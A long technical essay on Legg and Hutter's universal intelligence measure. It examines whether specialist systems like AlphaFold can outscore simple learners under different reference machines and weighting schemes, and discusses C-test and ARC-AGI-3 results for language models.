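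The new version of the C-test gives some idea of how well these models find patterns. Hernández-Orallo's items are sequences such as H, H, L, B, B, C, the first letters of the chemical symbols in order. The model has to supply the next five terms. He measures difficulty in bits, by finding the cheapest hint that lets a small language model continue the sequence and adding a charge for the length of its reasoning. (These bits depend on the small model's knowledge of human culture, so they can't be compared with program lengths in C or BF.)

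Twelve models took the test, and success rates were generally lower on harder items. The fitted success rate for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol fell from two-thirds at 129 bits to one-third at 190. For OLMo-2-7B, a small open model, it fell by the same amount between 8 and 10 bits. Language models therefore range from very weak generalists to strong ones.

In sequence tests, the questions don't respond to the answers, so an agent never needs to explore. Legg and Veness had pointed out this limitation in the original C-test. *When Greedy Wins* (2025) reports that language models are weak at exploring and often settle on whatever has been rewarded so far instead of looking for something better. Suppose the left button gives a reward 40% of the time and the right one 60%. An agent that tries the left button first, gets a reward and never tries the other will keep earning the lower rate. Freq avoids this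 because it keeps taking some random actions. The paper also found that training on rewards from such tasks helps, and that the trained models' strategies worked in unfamiliar tasks and in tasks six times longer than those used in training.

*When Do We Need LLMs?* (2026) compares language models with conventional algorithms on choices of this kind. The language models' advantage depended more on how complicated the reward rule was than on whether the task involved text. A simple numerical algorithm was sometimes enough even for language tasks. Methods that explicitly modeled the rewards and their uncertainty generally did better than showing a language model the past results and asking it to choose. Υ puts much of its weight on simple environments, where a language model may have little advantage over a table.

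The models do much better in richer games. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) introduces a benchmark of interactive puzzles that gives the player no instructions or objective. According to *Can LLMs Improve Their Own Harness?* (2026), the player sees one or more colored grids of 64 by 64 cells, the available actions and its progress through the levels. It has to work out what the objects are, what the actions do and what completes a level. The player earns credit only for completed levels, and earns less if it needed more actions than humans did.

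OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with the standard setup in September 2026, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. That setup lets the model carry forward notes it chooses to keep. The news site EconoTimes (2026) reports that the model scored 99.9% with a different setup, called a provider adapter. In December, Faisal (2026) reported in *ARC Prize 2026* that its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, scored 100%, also with a provider adapter.

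The gap between 62.7% and 99.9% comes from the code around the model. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes a similar effect with the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, whose score tripled when OpenAI let it keep its previous reasoning and compressed long conversations. In one game, no leading model on the official leaderboard had solved more than the first level, but GPT-5.6 Sol solved all six with these settings. A model with fixed weights can learn during a test only through its memory, so that memory has to count as part of the agent.

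A model also does better when it writes what it has learned as a program. In *Schema* (2026), a language model writes a program that describes how the game works, then uses the program to plan. This raised scores by 34 to 41 percentage points compared with the models' ordinary coding tools. On one level, the agent that wrote a program needed 279 actions, while an agent that took notes in prose kept going back over the rules and needed 1,219.

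People designed ARC-AGI-3's games rather than sampling them from the universal distribution, and later levels count for more, whereas Υ gives the most weight to the simplest environments. Completing a level is also a clearer signal than an unexplained number. Still, the results leave little doubt that a current language model with a memory can learn what an unfamiliar environment rewards. By the break-even condition, even a tiny advantage in simple games would be enough for it to outscore AlphaFold.

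It's harder to say whether such a model would beat Freq or Q-learning on AIQ. None of the AIQ studies above tested one. A run of 100,000 rounds would produce a very long conversation, so the model's score would depend heavily on how the wrapper compressed it. The model's tendency to settle too early could also lower its score in games with random payouts. But if the wrapper let it run code, it could write a Q-learning program in its first few rounds and use it to play the rest.

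## Can a different reference machine reverse the ranking?

The comparisons so far measured program length in C or BF, where a simple game takes far less code than any protein test. Other reference machines can change the ranking. With rewards between 0 and 1, any frozen specialist outscores the table learner on some universal computer, and on some its score is arbitrarily close to the highest possible. Nobody has found a non-arbitrary rule that excludes all of these machines.

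### Why the invariance theorem doesn't protect the order

Switching between two reference machines changes any environment's complexity by at most c bits, where c is the length of the longer of the two programs that let each machine simulate the other. Legg and Hutter relied on this result, the invariance theorem, in 2006 when they wrote that "we simply pick one universal Turing machine and fix it".

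A change of up to c bits in an environment's complexity multiplies or divides its weight by up to 2^c, and some weights can rise while others fall. Switching reference machines could therefore raise the weight of every environment where AlphaFold leads and lower the weight of every environment where the learner leads. The theorem guarantees the order of two scores only if one is more than 2^(2c) times the other. Even for c = 1, the ratio must exceed four, but if AlphaFold scores 0.105 and the learner 0.13, it is only 1.24.

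The constant is much less of a problem in prediction. Leike and Hutter point out that an ideal predictor makes a limited number of mistakes on any computable sequence, and that changing the machine shifts this limit by a constant, which matters less as the sequence gets longer. In universal intelligence, the effect of changing the machine doesn't fade this way, because Υ applies the starting weights once and never revises them, however long the agent plays.

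According to *Realism about the external world* (2026), algorithmic information theorists usually prove only theorems that hold for every universal machine. By that standard, "the table learner outscores AlphaFold" is a claim about C, BF and similar machines, not a result about universal intelligence. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) instead assumes one canonical machine throughout, which makes every complexity definite but doesn't justify the choice of machine.

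Other measures have the same problem. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024) criticizes a definition of intelligence by François Chollet, who created the ARC puzzles, because the "allegedly innocent additive constant" makes one of the definition's central quantities depend heavily on the programming language.

### One added instruction

We can add one instruction to any language whose programs are strings of bits, so that the single bit 1 is a complete program that runs the 100-protein environment. If a program starts with 0, the machine skips that bit and runs the rest as before.

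The new machine is still universal, and every old program still works at a cost of one extra bit. The protein environment now has a weight of 1/2, and all other weights have halved. Suppose AlphaFold scored 0.105 on the old machine and the table learner 0.13, and that the learner's nonsense structures earn 0.05 on the protein test. The new scores are

- AlphaFold: 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.105 = 0.50
- Table learner: 0.5 × 0.05 + 0.5 × 0.13 = 0.09

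AlphaFold would win on the new machine unless the learner's lead on the old one was more than 0.85.

Hibbard (2008), in *Distribution of Environments in Formal Measures of Intelligence*, proved a general version. He picks any environment and gives it the program "1". Programs that start with one to n zeros and then a 1 never finish, and ordinary programs must start with n + 1 zeros, so all the other environments together weigh less than 2^(−n). With n = 10 and the protein test as the chosen environment, AlphaFold scores at least 0.45 and the learner less than 0.03.

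A lemma of Leike and Hutter's allows an even more lopsided mixture, with 99.9% of the weight on the protein test and 0.1% on everything else. AlphaFold then scores about 0.9. A look-up table of the 100 measured structures would still beat it, scoring at least 0.999. AIXI using the same machine would do about as well as the table, because it would start out almost certain that it was in this environment, whose program contains the answers.

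### Punishing every agent that isn't AlphaFold

Leike and Hutter's main construction can bring any computable policy, including frozen AlphaFold with its wrapper, almost to the top. They call the resulting weights the *dogmatic prior* because AIXI then follows the policy like a dogma.

1. Start with the mixture of all environments in proportion to their ordinary weights. An agent's expected reward in this mixture is its ordinary score.
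2. Define a trap. The trap behaves exactly like the mixture as long as each of the agent's actions is the one AlphaFold would have taken. After the first different action, it pays zero forever.
3. Build a reference machine that gives the trap a weight of 1/2 and the original mixture a weight of ε/2. With ε = 0.01, the trap has 100 times the weight of everything else.
4. Consider AIXI on this machine. While it copies AlphaFold, the trap and the original mixture send the same observations with the same probabilities, so it never learns which one it's in. It stays 99% sure that it's in the trap.
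5. If AIXI deviates, it can earn a reward only in the remaining 1% of cases, so it expects less than 0.01. If it keeps copying, it expects whatever AlphaFold would earn. As long as that is more than 0.01, copying is the only optimal action.

Later rewards count for less in Leike and Hutter's version of the measure, so the trap has to work only until the remaining reward is negligible. A small enough ε keeps it working that long. AIXI then earns almost exactly what AlphaFold earns. Because AIXI has the highest possible score on its own machine, AlphaFold's score is within any chosen margin of the maximum.

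The construction lowers the maximum score to about AlphaFold's, without raising AlphaFold's. Leike and Hutter's equations imply that copying AlphaFold is worth the same as before, so in the example AlphaFold would still score 0.105 (with the weights rescaled to the same total). The table learner tries random actions, so it would soon send a symbol that AlphaFold wouldn't, and after that it would earn almost nothing.

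A better protein model would also stop receiving rewards if it sent even one digit that was closer to the measured structure than AlphaFold's. On this machine, the score measures how long an agent behaves exactly like AlphaFold. Leike and Hutter note that a machine of the same kind makes "do nothing" almost the most intelligent policy.

(The trap does need a slightly larger class of environments than Legg and Hutter's, because a program can only approximate the mixture from below. The machines that favor the protein test don't need this.)

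Leike and Hutter conclude that AIXI is a relative theory of intelligence. *Computational Dualism and Objective Superintelligence* (2023) goes further, arguing that any claim about the performance of software alone is subjective because it depends on what interprets the software. A relative score can still be informative if everyone knows which reference machine it uses. The question is whether some machines are better choices than others.

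### How much does the rigging cost?

One might exclude a rigged machine for being too complicated. Leike and Hutter give upper bounds on the number of bits needed to describe each of their machines on an ordinary one. For the dogmatic prior, the bound is the policy's complexity, plus a small term for ε and a constant that doesn't depend on the policy.

AlphaFold 2's neural network has about 93 million parameters. At 16 bits each, they take about 1.5 billion bits, and the code adds little to that. If the database of related sequences counts as part of the agent, each terabyte of it adds 8 trillion bits.

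A shorter description may exist, because the program could store the training code and data and repeat the training. At the earlier estimate of 5,500 bits per protein, 100,000 training structures would take 550 million bits. That estimate omits most of the atoms and all the related sequences, and storing them could cancel the saving. A program that simulated the structures instead of storing them would need only 130 million bits for the amino acid sequences, but the model it trained would closely resemble AlphaFold rather than copy it exactly.

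A machine that favors the protein test takes far fewer bits to describe than one that favors AlphaFold itself, because it needs only a description of the test. That takes about 290,000 bits if the program simulates the structures. The machine's description can't be much shorter than the test's true complexity, which is unknown, because anyone who had a short description of the machine could add the one-bit program "1" and get a short description of the test on the original machine. A rule that allowed only machines with descriptions under, say, 1,000 bits would therefore stop AlphaFold from winning by predicting structures, unless the physics of folding has a surprisingly short program.

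But AlphaFold can outscore the table learner without predicting anything. Its wrapper always outputs the same filler symbol first, while the learner starts with a random action. Suppose an environment gives the full reward if the first action is that filler symbol and zero otherwise. Its program might take 60 characters of C, or 480 bits. On a reference machine that gives this environment 99.9% of the weight, AlphaFold scores above 0.999 and the learner scores about 0.5 if there are two possible actions. Leike and Hutter use the same method to push AIXI's score below any ε, with an environment that gives zero reward forever after AIXI's first action.

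Requiring symmetry instead would still allow a reversal. On a machine that gives every environment the same weight as its reward-reversed twin, AlphaFold always scores exactly zero, so neither the protein test nor the first-action game can raise its score. But in the earlier game that rewards changing actions, the table learner earns 36% of the reward, and it loses 51% in the twin. If these two environments carry almost all the weight, the learner scores about −0.075, below AlphaFold's zero. Requiring the machine to treat all actions alike wouldn't exclude this game either, because renaming the two actions leaves it unchanged.

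| What gets most of the weight | Rough size of the addition | How AlphaFold wins |
|---|---|---|
| A trap for agents that don't copy AlphaFold | 1.5 billion bits | By being AlphaFold |
| The test with 100 natural proteins | 290,000 bits | By predicting structures |
| The game that pays for changing actions, and its twin | 700 bits | By ignoring rewards |
| The game that the first action decides | 480 bits | By opening with the right symbol |

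### Would a simplicity rule help?

Hibbard thinks his proof shows that the measure needs a constraint on the reference machine. He suggests using an ordinary programming language with built-in arithmetic and setting a minimum program length so that no single environment can dominate. C would meet the first condition, and because it dates from the 1970s, nobody can have designed it to favor a protein model. With C, the learner is still far ahead in the break-even calculation, so getting a different result would require arguing for a different language.

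Leike and Hutter discuss a more formal rule, which fixes an ordinary machine and accepts another only if each can simulate the other with a short program. Another of their constructions shows why both directions matter. This machine completely scrambles the agent's first m actions by combining them with m random bits from the start of the program. If only the first m rounds count, every policy gets the same score, so AlphaFold, the table learner and AIXI tie. Even when m is a million, the ordinary machine can simulate this one with a short program, because the number "a million" has a short description, but the reverse simulation takes a million bits.

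Leike and Hutter object that their two-way rule only moves the choice to the starting machine. It's also hard to decide how short the simulating programs must be. A limit of 1,000 bits allows the first-action game. But by the invariance theorem, guaranteeing the order of scores like 0.105 and 0.13 would require a limit well under one bit, which leaves essentially no choice of machine.

The limited experimental evidence is more encouraging. In their AIQ experiments, Legg and Veness swapped the order of rewards and observations, lengthened the observations and allowed more computation, and the results stayed much the same. Vadinský found that the number of actions was an exception. Legg and Veness call their result a single data point, but they take some hope from it because BF was the first and only machine they tried. But these changes were all small, and every agent except the random baseline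 was a learner, so the experiments don't show how a specialist would score on a very different machine.

Legg and Veness also think that AIXI would do well on any machine if it could train on sample environments before the test. This training would protect it from an unlucky first action. Frozen AlphaFold couldn't benefit, because the training wouldn't change it.

### Is any machine natural?

Müller, in *Stationary Algorithmic Probability*, tried to define natural machines mathematically, using the idea that unnatural machines are hard to imitate. His example of an unnatural machine resembles the protein machine above. It prints a particular string of a million random bits when given the program "0", and runs ordinary programs when a 1 is added to the front. This machine can imitate an ordinary computer with one extra bit per program, but the ordinary computer needs about a million bits to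 imitate it.

To turn this into numbers, he feeds random bits to a universal computer. After each bit, the computer behaves like some other computer, so the bits produce a random walk from one machine to the next. If the share of time the walk spent at each machine settled to a fixed value, that share would be a natural weight for the machine, and rigged machines would get very little weight.

But the walk doesn't converge to a stable distribution. Müller constructs an infinite chain of universal computers, each of which imitates the next with a probability that quickly approaches 1. Once the walk enters this chain, it may never come back.

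Müller also found a more basic obstacle, which is that renaming all the outputs by a computable rule doesn't change how the machines imitate each other. A renaming could swap the protein test with the two-button game, giving the test the short program and the game the long one, and no one could tell from the pattern of imitation which version was the original. He argues that any other attempt to remove the dependence on the machine will run into the same ambiguity. Some restricted sets of computers have stable weights, but someone has to choose the set.

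Averaging over all universal machines doesn't remove the need to choose either, because someone has to choose a weight for each machine. Young (2026) proves in *Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction* that such a weighted average gives the same kind of distribution as a single universal machine, and that every distribution of this kind can be written as such an average. A suitable choice of weights can therefore reproduce the distribution of any one machine, including a rigged one.

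In *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction*, Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland (2026) measure simplicity relative to an observer rather than absolutely. They fix one computer and connect it to all the information the observer already has, such as a snapshot of the internet. The text of *Hamlet* then has a short description, because a brief download command can produce it. They prove that another predictor can beat this machine's ideal predictor only to the extent that its code contains extra information about the data.

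Their theorem concerns prediction, not Legg–Hutter scores, but the same machine can be used in Υ. A program for the protein test could download measured structures from the public Protein Data Bank instead of storing or simulating them. Twenty bits are enough to pick one entry out of a million, so 100 proteins need 2,000 bits. With 500 characters of code for fetching and grading, the test takes about 6,000 bits instead of 290,000, and its weight rises from about 10^(−87,000) to 10^(−1,800). The two-button game still takes about 480 bits, so the learner still ranks higher.

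### What would a machine that resembles the world do for specialists?

Legg and Veness observe that each reference machine gives more weight to environments that are easy to describe on it. A machine like the programming language Lisp gives more weight to environments built from lists, and one like Prolog to environments with logical rules. If the machine has to be complex, they think it should resemble the real world, so that the weight of each challenge reflects how likely an agent is to meet it. A less ambitious version would include three-dimensional space and elementary physics.

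Building elementary physics into the reference machine wouldn't help AlphaFold much, because the test program would still have to supply the quantum mechanics. If the machine included quantum mechanics too, a test on random amino acid chains would need only the amino acids' chemical formulas and the grading code, about 5,800 bits. Weather models would gain from built-in fluid flow, which might shorten the program for the smooth planet from 80,000 bits to 8,000. But the same machine would also shorten the programs for many simple physical games. If catching a ball took 1,000 bits, a learner that was even slightly better at it than a frozen weather model would still score higher overall.

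*Ultimate Intelligence Part I* (Özkural, 2015) proposes using the universe as the reference machine. The complexity of a message is then the volume of the smallest physical device that can produce it. Under this definition, the device for a protein test could contain real proteins and let them fold, though it would also need an instrument to measure their shapes. Özkural admits that the universe is the lowest-level computer possible, and that solving large-scale problems with it would require adding knowledge of each domain separately. He reports that Ray Solomonoff, who founded the theory of universal prediction, had also considered an objective reference machine but rejected it because it contained no prior knowledge.

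Legg and Veness's full version, with challenges weighted by how often they occur, would change specialists' scores the most. If one challenge in a million were to predict a protein structure, AlphaFold would earn about 0.0000009 from its specialty, which is tiny but no longer has thousands of zeros after the decimal point. Reversed goals would also lose their equal weight, because they are rare in practice.

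The table learner could lose most of its advantage. It learns only when exactly the same observation comes back, and Hibbard points out that the physical world never repeats itself precisely. People cope by recognizing that a new situation is similar to an old one, which a table can't do. With a camera image as its observation, the learner would find an empty table entry in almost every round and act at random. AlphaFold could then outscore it, although AlphaFold's score might still depend less on its protein predictions than on how well the wrapper's default response happens to do in the other 999,999 challenges. Freq ignores observations, so it would keep its advantage wherever one action is usually best. A language model with a memory would be much harder to beat, because it can recognize similar situations.

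## Do other ways of weighting environments give specialists more credit?

Changing the reference machine keeps the rule that each extra bit of complexity halves an environment's weight, but several researchers have proposed changing the rule itself. Most of their proposals leave AlphaFold and the weather models with about the same scores. Nearly all of the proposals that raise a specialist's score do so because someone has put information about its domain into the weights.

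### Is there a good reason to favor simple environments?

The economists Dominitz and Manski (2025), in *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence*, approve of judging decisions across a wide range of environments, but not of using Occam's razor to weight them. They find "simplicity" vague and think people interpret it very differently. They also know of no "serious foundation for the belief that simpler environments" are more likely to be true. They point out that science finds both simple and complex things, such as elementary particles and the galaxies they form. Machine-learning researchers argue for simplicity on the basis of computing requirements and how well a model's predictions carry over to new data, without assuming that the truth is simple.

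Kolmogorov complexity is exact once someone has fixed a reference machine, which answers the charge of vagueness. The charge about truth is harder to answer, because Legg and Hutter's IQ-test example shows only that people reason as if simple rules were more likely.

The best reply on Legg and Hutter's side doesn't need simple environments to be more common. Take any other set of weights that a program can calculate, and call it p. A standard theorem states that, up to a constant factor,

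**2^(−K(μ)) ≥ 2^(−K(p)) × p(μ)**

where K(p) is the length of the shortest program that calculates p. Simplicity weighting therefore gives every environment at least a fixed fraction of the weight that p gives it. If the world favors complicated environments according to some computable rule, simplicity weighting already allows for that rule, at a cost of K(p) bits. No computable set of weights has this property against all of its rivals.

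This argument strongly supports using simplicity to set an agent's initial beliefs, because evidence soon makes up for the lost fraction. It gives less support for using simplicity to weight a score, because evidence never changes the weights in Υ.

The inequality also limits how much credit any computable alternative can give a specialist. Rearranged, it gives p(μ) ≤ 2^(K(p) − K(μ)), again up to a constant. As with the rigged reference machines, a rule that gave the test with 100 natural proteins a weight of one in a million would take nearly as many bits to describe as the test itself.

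Dominitz and Manski's framework, decision theory, can begin without any weights. It first discards every option that is *dominated*, meaning that some other option does at least as well in every possible situation and better in at least one. AlphaFold does better on proteins and the table learner does better at the two-button game, so neither dominates the other. Dominitz and Manski say there is no single best way to choose among the remaining options, only reasonable ways. Ranking AlphaFold against the learner therefore requires a further assumption, and each proposal below makes a different one.

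### Charging for running time

Kolmogorov complexity ignores running time. The computer scientist Leonid Levin proposed a measure, Kt, that charges for it. In the formula that Insa-Cabrera, Hernandez-Orallo and colleagues (2012), in *The anYnt Project Intelligence Test*, give,

**Kt(x) = the minimum, over programs p that produce x, of (length of p + log₂ of p's running time)**

If the weight is 2^(−Kt), doubling the running time halves it. Even long simulations add few bits to Kt, though, because it counts only the logarithm of the running time. A standard way to simulate folding treats atoms as balls joined by springs. Following 100,000 atoms for a millisecond, in steps of a femtosecond (a millionth of a billionth of a second), takes 10^12 steps. At 1,000 operations per atom per step, that makes 10^20 operations, which add only about 66 bits. A year of weather on the smooth planet, on the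 AIFS ENS grid with ten-minute steps, takes around 4 × 10^14 operations and adds 49 bits to an 80,000-bit program.

Known methods of exact quantum simulation, however, have to track every combination of the electrons' positions. A protein of 300 amino acids has about 18,000 electrons. With only 1,000 possible positions per electron, there are 1,000^18,000 combinations, which adds about 180,000 bits to Kt. Surrounding the protein with 10,000 water molecules adds another 100,000 electrons and a million bits. Storing the 100 measured structures then takes fewer bits than simulating them, so the Kt of the test is at most about 550,000 bits, and its weight could fall from 10^(−87,000) to 10^(−166,000).

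The two-button game needs perhaps 1,000 operations, or 10 bits, so charging for time widens the table learner's lead over both specialists.

Counting running time as well as program length makes the choice of reference machine matter more. *Tests of Machine Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2007) points out that Kt is nearly independent of the reference machine only among machines that can simulate each other in linear time, meaning with at most a constant-factor slowdown. A quantum computer could simulate the electrons with far fewer operations than any known method on an ordinary computer. If it needed 10^30 operations, the running-time term in Kt would drop from over a million bits to about 100.

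The *speed prior*, which the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber introduced for predicting sequences, similarly penalizes long running times. *Loss Bounds and Time Complexity for Speed Priors* (2016) compares it with a variant based on Kt. In the variant, a program of length l that runs for t steps contributes 2^(−l)/t. In Schmidhuber's original, it contributes roughly 2^(−2l)/t, so each extra bit divides the weight by four instead of two, which is even worse for specialists. Both priors have the advantage of being computable, unlike the weights in Υ, but the original takes exponential time to compute and the variant takes doubly exponential time.

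### Giving the measure background knowledge

In *Tests of Machine Intelligence*, Legg and Hutter suggest another change for anyone who wants the measure to reflect world knowledge. It replaces K(μ) with K(μ|D), the length of the shortest program for the environment when the program can read background knowledge D, such as Wikipedia. D doesn't count toward the program's length.

Wikipedia would not help AlphaFold much. The English edition has roughly 30 billion characters, so a program can point to any place in it with 35 bits. Copying the chemical formulas of the 20 amino acids would take about 700 bits instead of 2,600. Even if Wikipedia supplied all the physics without adding any bits, the program would still have to list 100 natural protein sequences, most of which are not in any encyclopedia. Those sequences take 130,000 bits, which gives the environment a weight of about 10^(−39,000).

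A different D could change the result completely. If D were an archive of public software, it might include a complete protein test, with its sequences, measured structures and grading code. If the archive has a trillion characters, 40 bits are enough to find the test and run it, so the test's weight is about one in a trillion.

The same archive would also hold many small games, each as easy to point to as the protein test. When the prize in the two-button game shrinks by 1% a round, the table learner beats a fixed default by an average of 0.44 (0.94 against 0.5), while AlphaFold leads by 0.85 on the protein test (0.9 against 0.05). Two such games for each protein test are enough to put the learner ahead. Which system scores higher therefore depends on how often each kind of task appears in the archive, and that is up to whoever picks the archive.

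### Weighting by what an agent is likely to meet

The AI researcher Ben Goertzel drops the link to program length altogether. *The General Theory of General Intelligence* (2021) defines an agent's *pragmatic general intelligence* as its expected performance on goals drawn from one distribution, γ, in environments drawn from another, ν. Leaving out time scales, one can write it as

**Π(π) = Σ ν(μ) γ(g) V(μ,g,π)**

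where V is how well agent π achieves goal g in environment μ.

In a laboratory where nine requests in ten are protein sequences and the tenth is a two-button game, AlphaFold scores 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.86 and the table learner scores 0.9 × 0.05 + 0.1 × 0.94 = 0.14. At a company that only plays two-button games, AlphaFold scores 0.5 and the table learner scores 0.94. A weather model would likewise score highest at a forecasting center and poorly almost anywhere else.

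Separating goals from environments also fixes the problem with reversed rewards, because γ weights the reversed goal by how common it is. If one laboratory in a thousand wanted inaccurate structures, AlphaFold would keep 99.8% of its score from proteins.

However, Π no longer measures breadth unless ν and γ are broad, and Goertzel uses a separate metric for breadth. Π also gives an agent a separate score for each setting in which it might be used.

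Goertzel's *efficient* version divides performance by the computation used, which can rank a bad system above a good one. One AlphaFold prediction might take 10^15 operations, while the table learner could output a nonsense structure in 10^5. Per operation, the learner would score over 500 million times higher than AlphaFold on protein structure prediction. Dividing by computation makes more sense when both systems can do the task. For example, AIFS ENS would have a large advantage over a physics ensemble of similar accuracy because it is so fast.

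### Counting only tasks that people care about

Genewein and colleagues say that readers who find "all computable tasks" too broad could limit the measure to tasks of "current and future human interest", either by excluding all other tasks or by giving them a lower probability. They warn that excluding them entirely would invalidate many of AIXI's optimality guarantees. AIXI is certain to beat more specialized algorithms only as the set of tasks gets broader.

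Exclusion alone does little for AlphaFold. Written as a formula, it is

**Σ w(μ) V(μ,π), over environments μ in a chosen set H**

and everything depends on w. If w is still 2^(−K(μ)), removing the tasks nobody cares about leaves the relative weights of the others unchanged. Tic-tac-toe against a random opponent might take 2,000 bits, compared with 4,100 for a single small protein, which gives it about 10^630 times the weight. The table learner can pick up winning moves at tic-tac-toe because the same positions keep coming back. AlphaFold's wrapper would send its default.

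With equal weights, AlphaFold's credit for its specialty is large enough to write out as a decimal. If H contains 1,000 tasks and one of them is protein prediction, that task adds 0.0009 to AlphaFold's score. The table learner would do badly at most of the other 999, which involve language, images or physical work. But people care a lot about some simple learning problems. Choosing which of two advertisements to show is more or less a two-button game, and companies pay a lot to do it well. On the figures above, AlphaFold beats the learner only if H has more than about one protein task for every two problems of this kind.

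Even with equal weights, someone has to decide what counts as one task. Protein prediction could be one entry or ten, with separate entries for antibodies, membrane proteins and so on, and AlphaFold's credit would rise with the number of entries. Paid tasks are a less arbitrary unit. *Generative AI vs. AGI* (2023) describes a pragmatic approach, associated with the AI pioneer Nils Nilsson, that defines human-level AI as machines being able to do most of the tasks people do for pay. The paper notes that this approach implicitly assumes humans are the generally intelligent system we care about.

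Weighting environments by pay would probably undervalue both specialists. Nobody ever earned a salary for predicting the structures of millions of proteins, because it wasn't possible, and a weather model that produces 51 global forecasts in a minute doesn't replace 51 forecasters. Weighting by the value of the results would give both systems more credit, but someone would have to estimate what a protein structure is worth, including to people in the future.

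### Giving hard environments more weight

Hernández-Orallo and Dowe (2010), in *Measuring universal intelligence*, designed a test in which complex environments count for more than they do in Υ. They call it an *anytime* test because the tester can stop it at any time and still have an estimate, which improves the longer the test runs. The test adjusts the complexity of its environments to the agent's level, moving to harder ones when the agent does well, so the tester doesn't have to decide in advance how much weight simple and complex environments should get.

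For a specialist, this is worse than a fixed list. In the simplest balanced environments, AlphaFold's default earns about zero on average, so the test would not move it up, and it would never reach anything as complex as a protein. The table learner would do well in some of the first environments and advance at least a little. Hernández-Orallo and Dowe allow a tester to restrict the class of environments to measure a particular ability. AlphaFold would score excellently on a class made up of protein tests, but that score would measure only protein prediction.

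The anytime test measures an environment's complexity with Kt^max, a variant of Kt that charges for the environment's slowest response. Hernández-Orallo (2013), in *Complexity distribution of agent policies*, points out that this works in only one direction, because a very complex environment can be easy if a simple policy does well there. Hernández-Orallo (2014), in *A note about the generalisation of the C-tests*, therefore defines difficulty by the *policy*. An environment's difficulty h is the length of the shortest policy whose expected result is at least 1 − ε, for some tolerance ε. The score is then

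**Σ w(h) × (the weighted share of environments of difficulty h in which the agent reaches 1 − ε)**

summed over all levels of difficulty. Within a level, simpler environments still count for more. Across levels, the tester can choose any w, including equal weight for every level. The sum stays finite even then, because an agent can't pass an environment whose difficulty exceeds the length of the agent's own program.

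This removes most of the baseline score. The environment that always gives reward has the lowest possible difficulty, so it counts only toward the first level, and the one that never gives reward has infinite difficulty.

AlphaFold's program is about 1.5 billion bits long, so in principle it could score on levels up to 1.5 billion, while a table learner of a few thousand bits can't score on levels beyond a few thousand. In practice AlphaFold gains almost nothing. The difficulty of the 100-protein test is at most a little above 290,000 bits, far less than AlphaFold's length, because a policy could contain the test's own program and use it to work out the right answers, however long that took. The test shares its level with an enormous number of environments that reward the agent for reciting a stored random string, and together those environments weigh around a billionth on the original scale.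 Giving the level a full share of the score multiplies the protein test's weight by about a billion, which only raises it from 10^(−87,000) to 10^(−86,991).

Hernández-Orallo also considers a practical version with a maximum difficulty of, for example, 200 bits, since finding a policy of that length without prior knowledge is already very hard. That limit would exclude protein and weather tasks completely.

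The tolerance ε also affects which systems pass. AlphaFold averages 0.9 on the 100-protein test, so it just passes with ε = 0.1 and fails with ε = 0.05. The two-button game has one version that rewards the left button and one that rewards the right. Both have very low difficulty, because "always press left" and "always press right" are very short policies. If the prizes halve every round, the table learner collects 65% in each version and fails both, while a specialist that presses left by default passes one. A weak generalist that usually does fairly well can therefore score lower than a specialist whose default happens to be perfect in half the environments. If the prizes shrink by 1% a round instead, the learner collects 94% and passes both versions with ε = 0.1.

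### Replacing the average with a ladder

Hibbard proposed a measure in 2011 that has no weights at all. The agent plays a guessing game against a series of competitors, each of which produces a sequence of symbols and tries to be unpredictable. *Measuring Intelligence and Growth Rate* (2021) explains that the score depends on how fast the running times of the competitors it defeats can grow. In simplified form,

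**H(π) = the highest level m such that π defeats every competitor allowed at level m**

where higher levels allow running times that grow faster.

AlphaFold gets credit for a level only if it beats every competitor at that level. A competitor could in principle use the coordinates of folded proteins as its sequence, and AlphaFold might guess some of them, but it can't beat even the simplest competitors. If the wrapper's default is to send 0 forever, a competitor that sends 1 forever defeats it. AIFS ENS loses in the same way, so both get the lowest score.

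The table learner probably gets the lowest score too. If defeating a competitor means eventually guessing every symbol correctly, the learner fails because it never stops taking random actions. A version that gradually stopped would learn to match a constant sequence. But if its table records only the last symbol, it can't learn the repeating pattern 0, 0, 1, because a 0 is sometimes followed by another 0 and sometimes by a 1. A competitor that produces this pattern is about as fast as a competitor can be. The measure therefore separates strong predictors from each other but gives specialists and weak generalists the same lowest score.

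*Measuring Intelligence and Growth Rate* calls Hibbard's method of comparing growth rates "somewhat arbitrary" and describes other methods, each of which gives a different measure of intelligence.

### Letting environments vote

*Intelligence via ultrafilters* compares two agents by treating environments as voters. Each environment votes for the agent that earns more reward there, regardless of the margin. Alexander defends ignoring the margin by noting that every environment has an otherwise identical counterpart whose rewards are 10,000 times larger.

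This would suit systems that are slightly superhuman. GenCast's lead of 0.016 over the physics ensemble in the earlier example would count as a full vote.

One can't simply count the votes, because there are infinitely many. Alexander uses an *ultrafilter*, a mathematical object that specifies which sets of environments are winning blocs. The rule for comparing agents A and B is

**A ranks above B if {environments where A earns more than B} is a winning bloc**

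If you divide the environments into two groups, exactly one group is a winning bloc. Adding environments to a winning bloc leaves it winning, and the overlap of two winning blocs is also a winning bloc. To prevent one environment from deciding everything, Alexander uses *free* ultrafilters, in which no single environment is a winning bloc. No finite set of environments can be a winning bloc either, because you could keep dividing it and keeping the winning part until a single environment was left. People will only ever run a finite number of protein tests, so those tests have no influence on the result.

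AlphaFold could still win, because the set of possible protein tests is infinite. Any infinite set of environments is a winning bloc under some free ultrafilter, even if the set is a vanishingly small part of the whole list. Some ultrafilters therefore rank AlphaFold above the table learner, and others do the opposite. (Alexander's method covers only deterministic agents, so the learner would have to take its "random" actions from a fixed list.) Reversed rewards can force a tie in a weighted sum, but not under an ultrafilter. AlphaFold beats the learner in the original protein tests and loses in their twins, but at most one of those two groups is a winning bloc, so the wins and losses don't cancel out.

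Combining the two agents doesn't help. A team could wait until AlphaFold and the learner would act differently, then use the history so far to choose one of them and act as that agent permanently. Alexander proves that under any ultrafilter, such a team ties exactly with one of its two members, so it never ranks above both. The tie occurs because either the environments where the team acts as AlphaFold form a winning bloc, or the remaining environments do.

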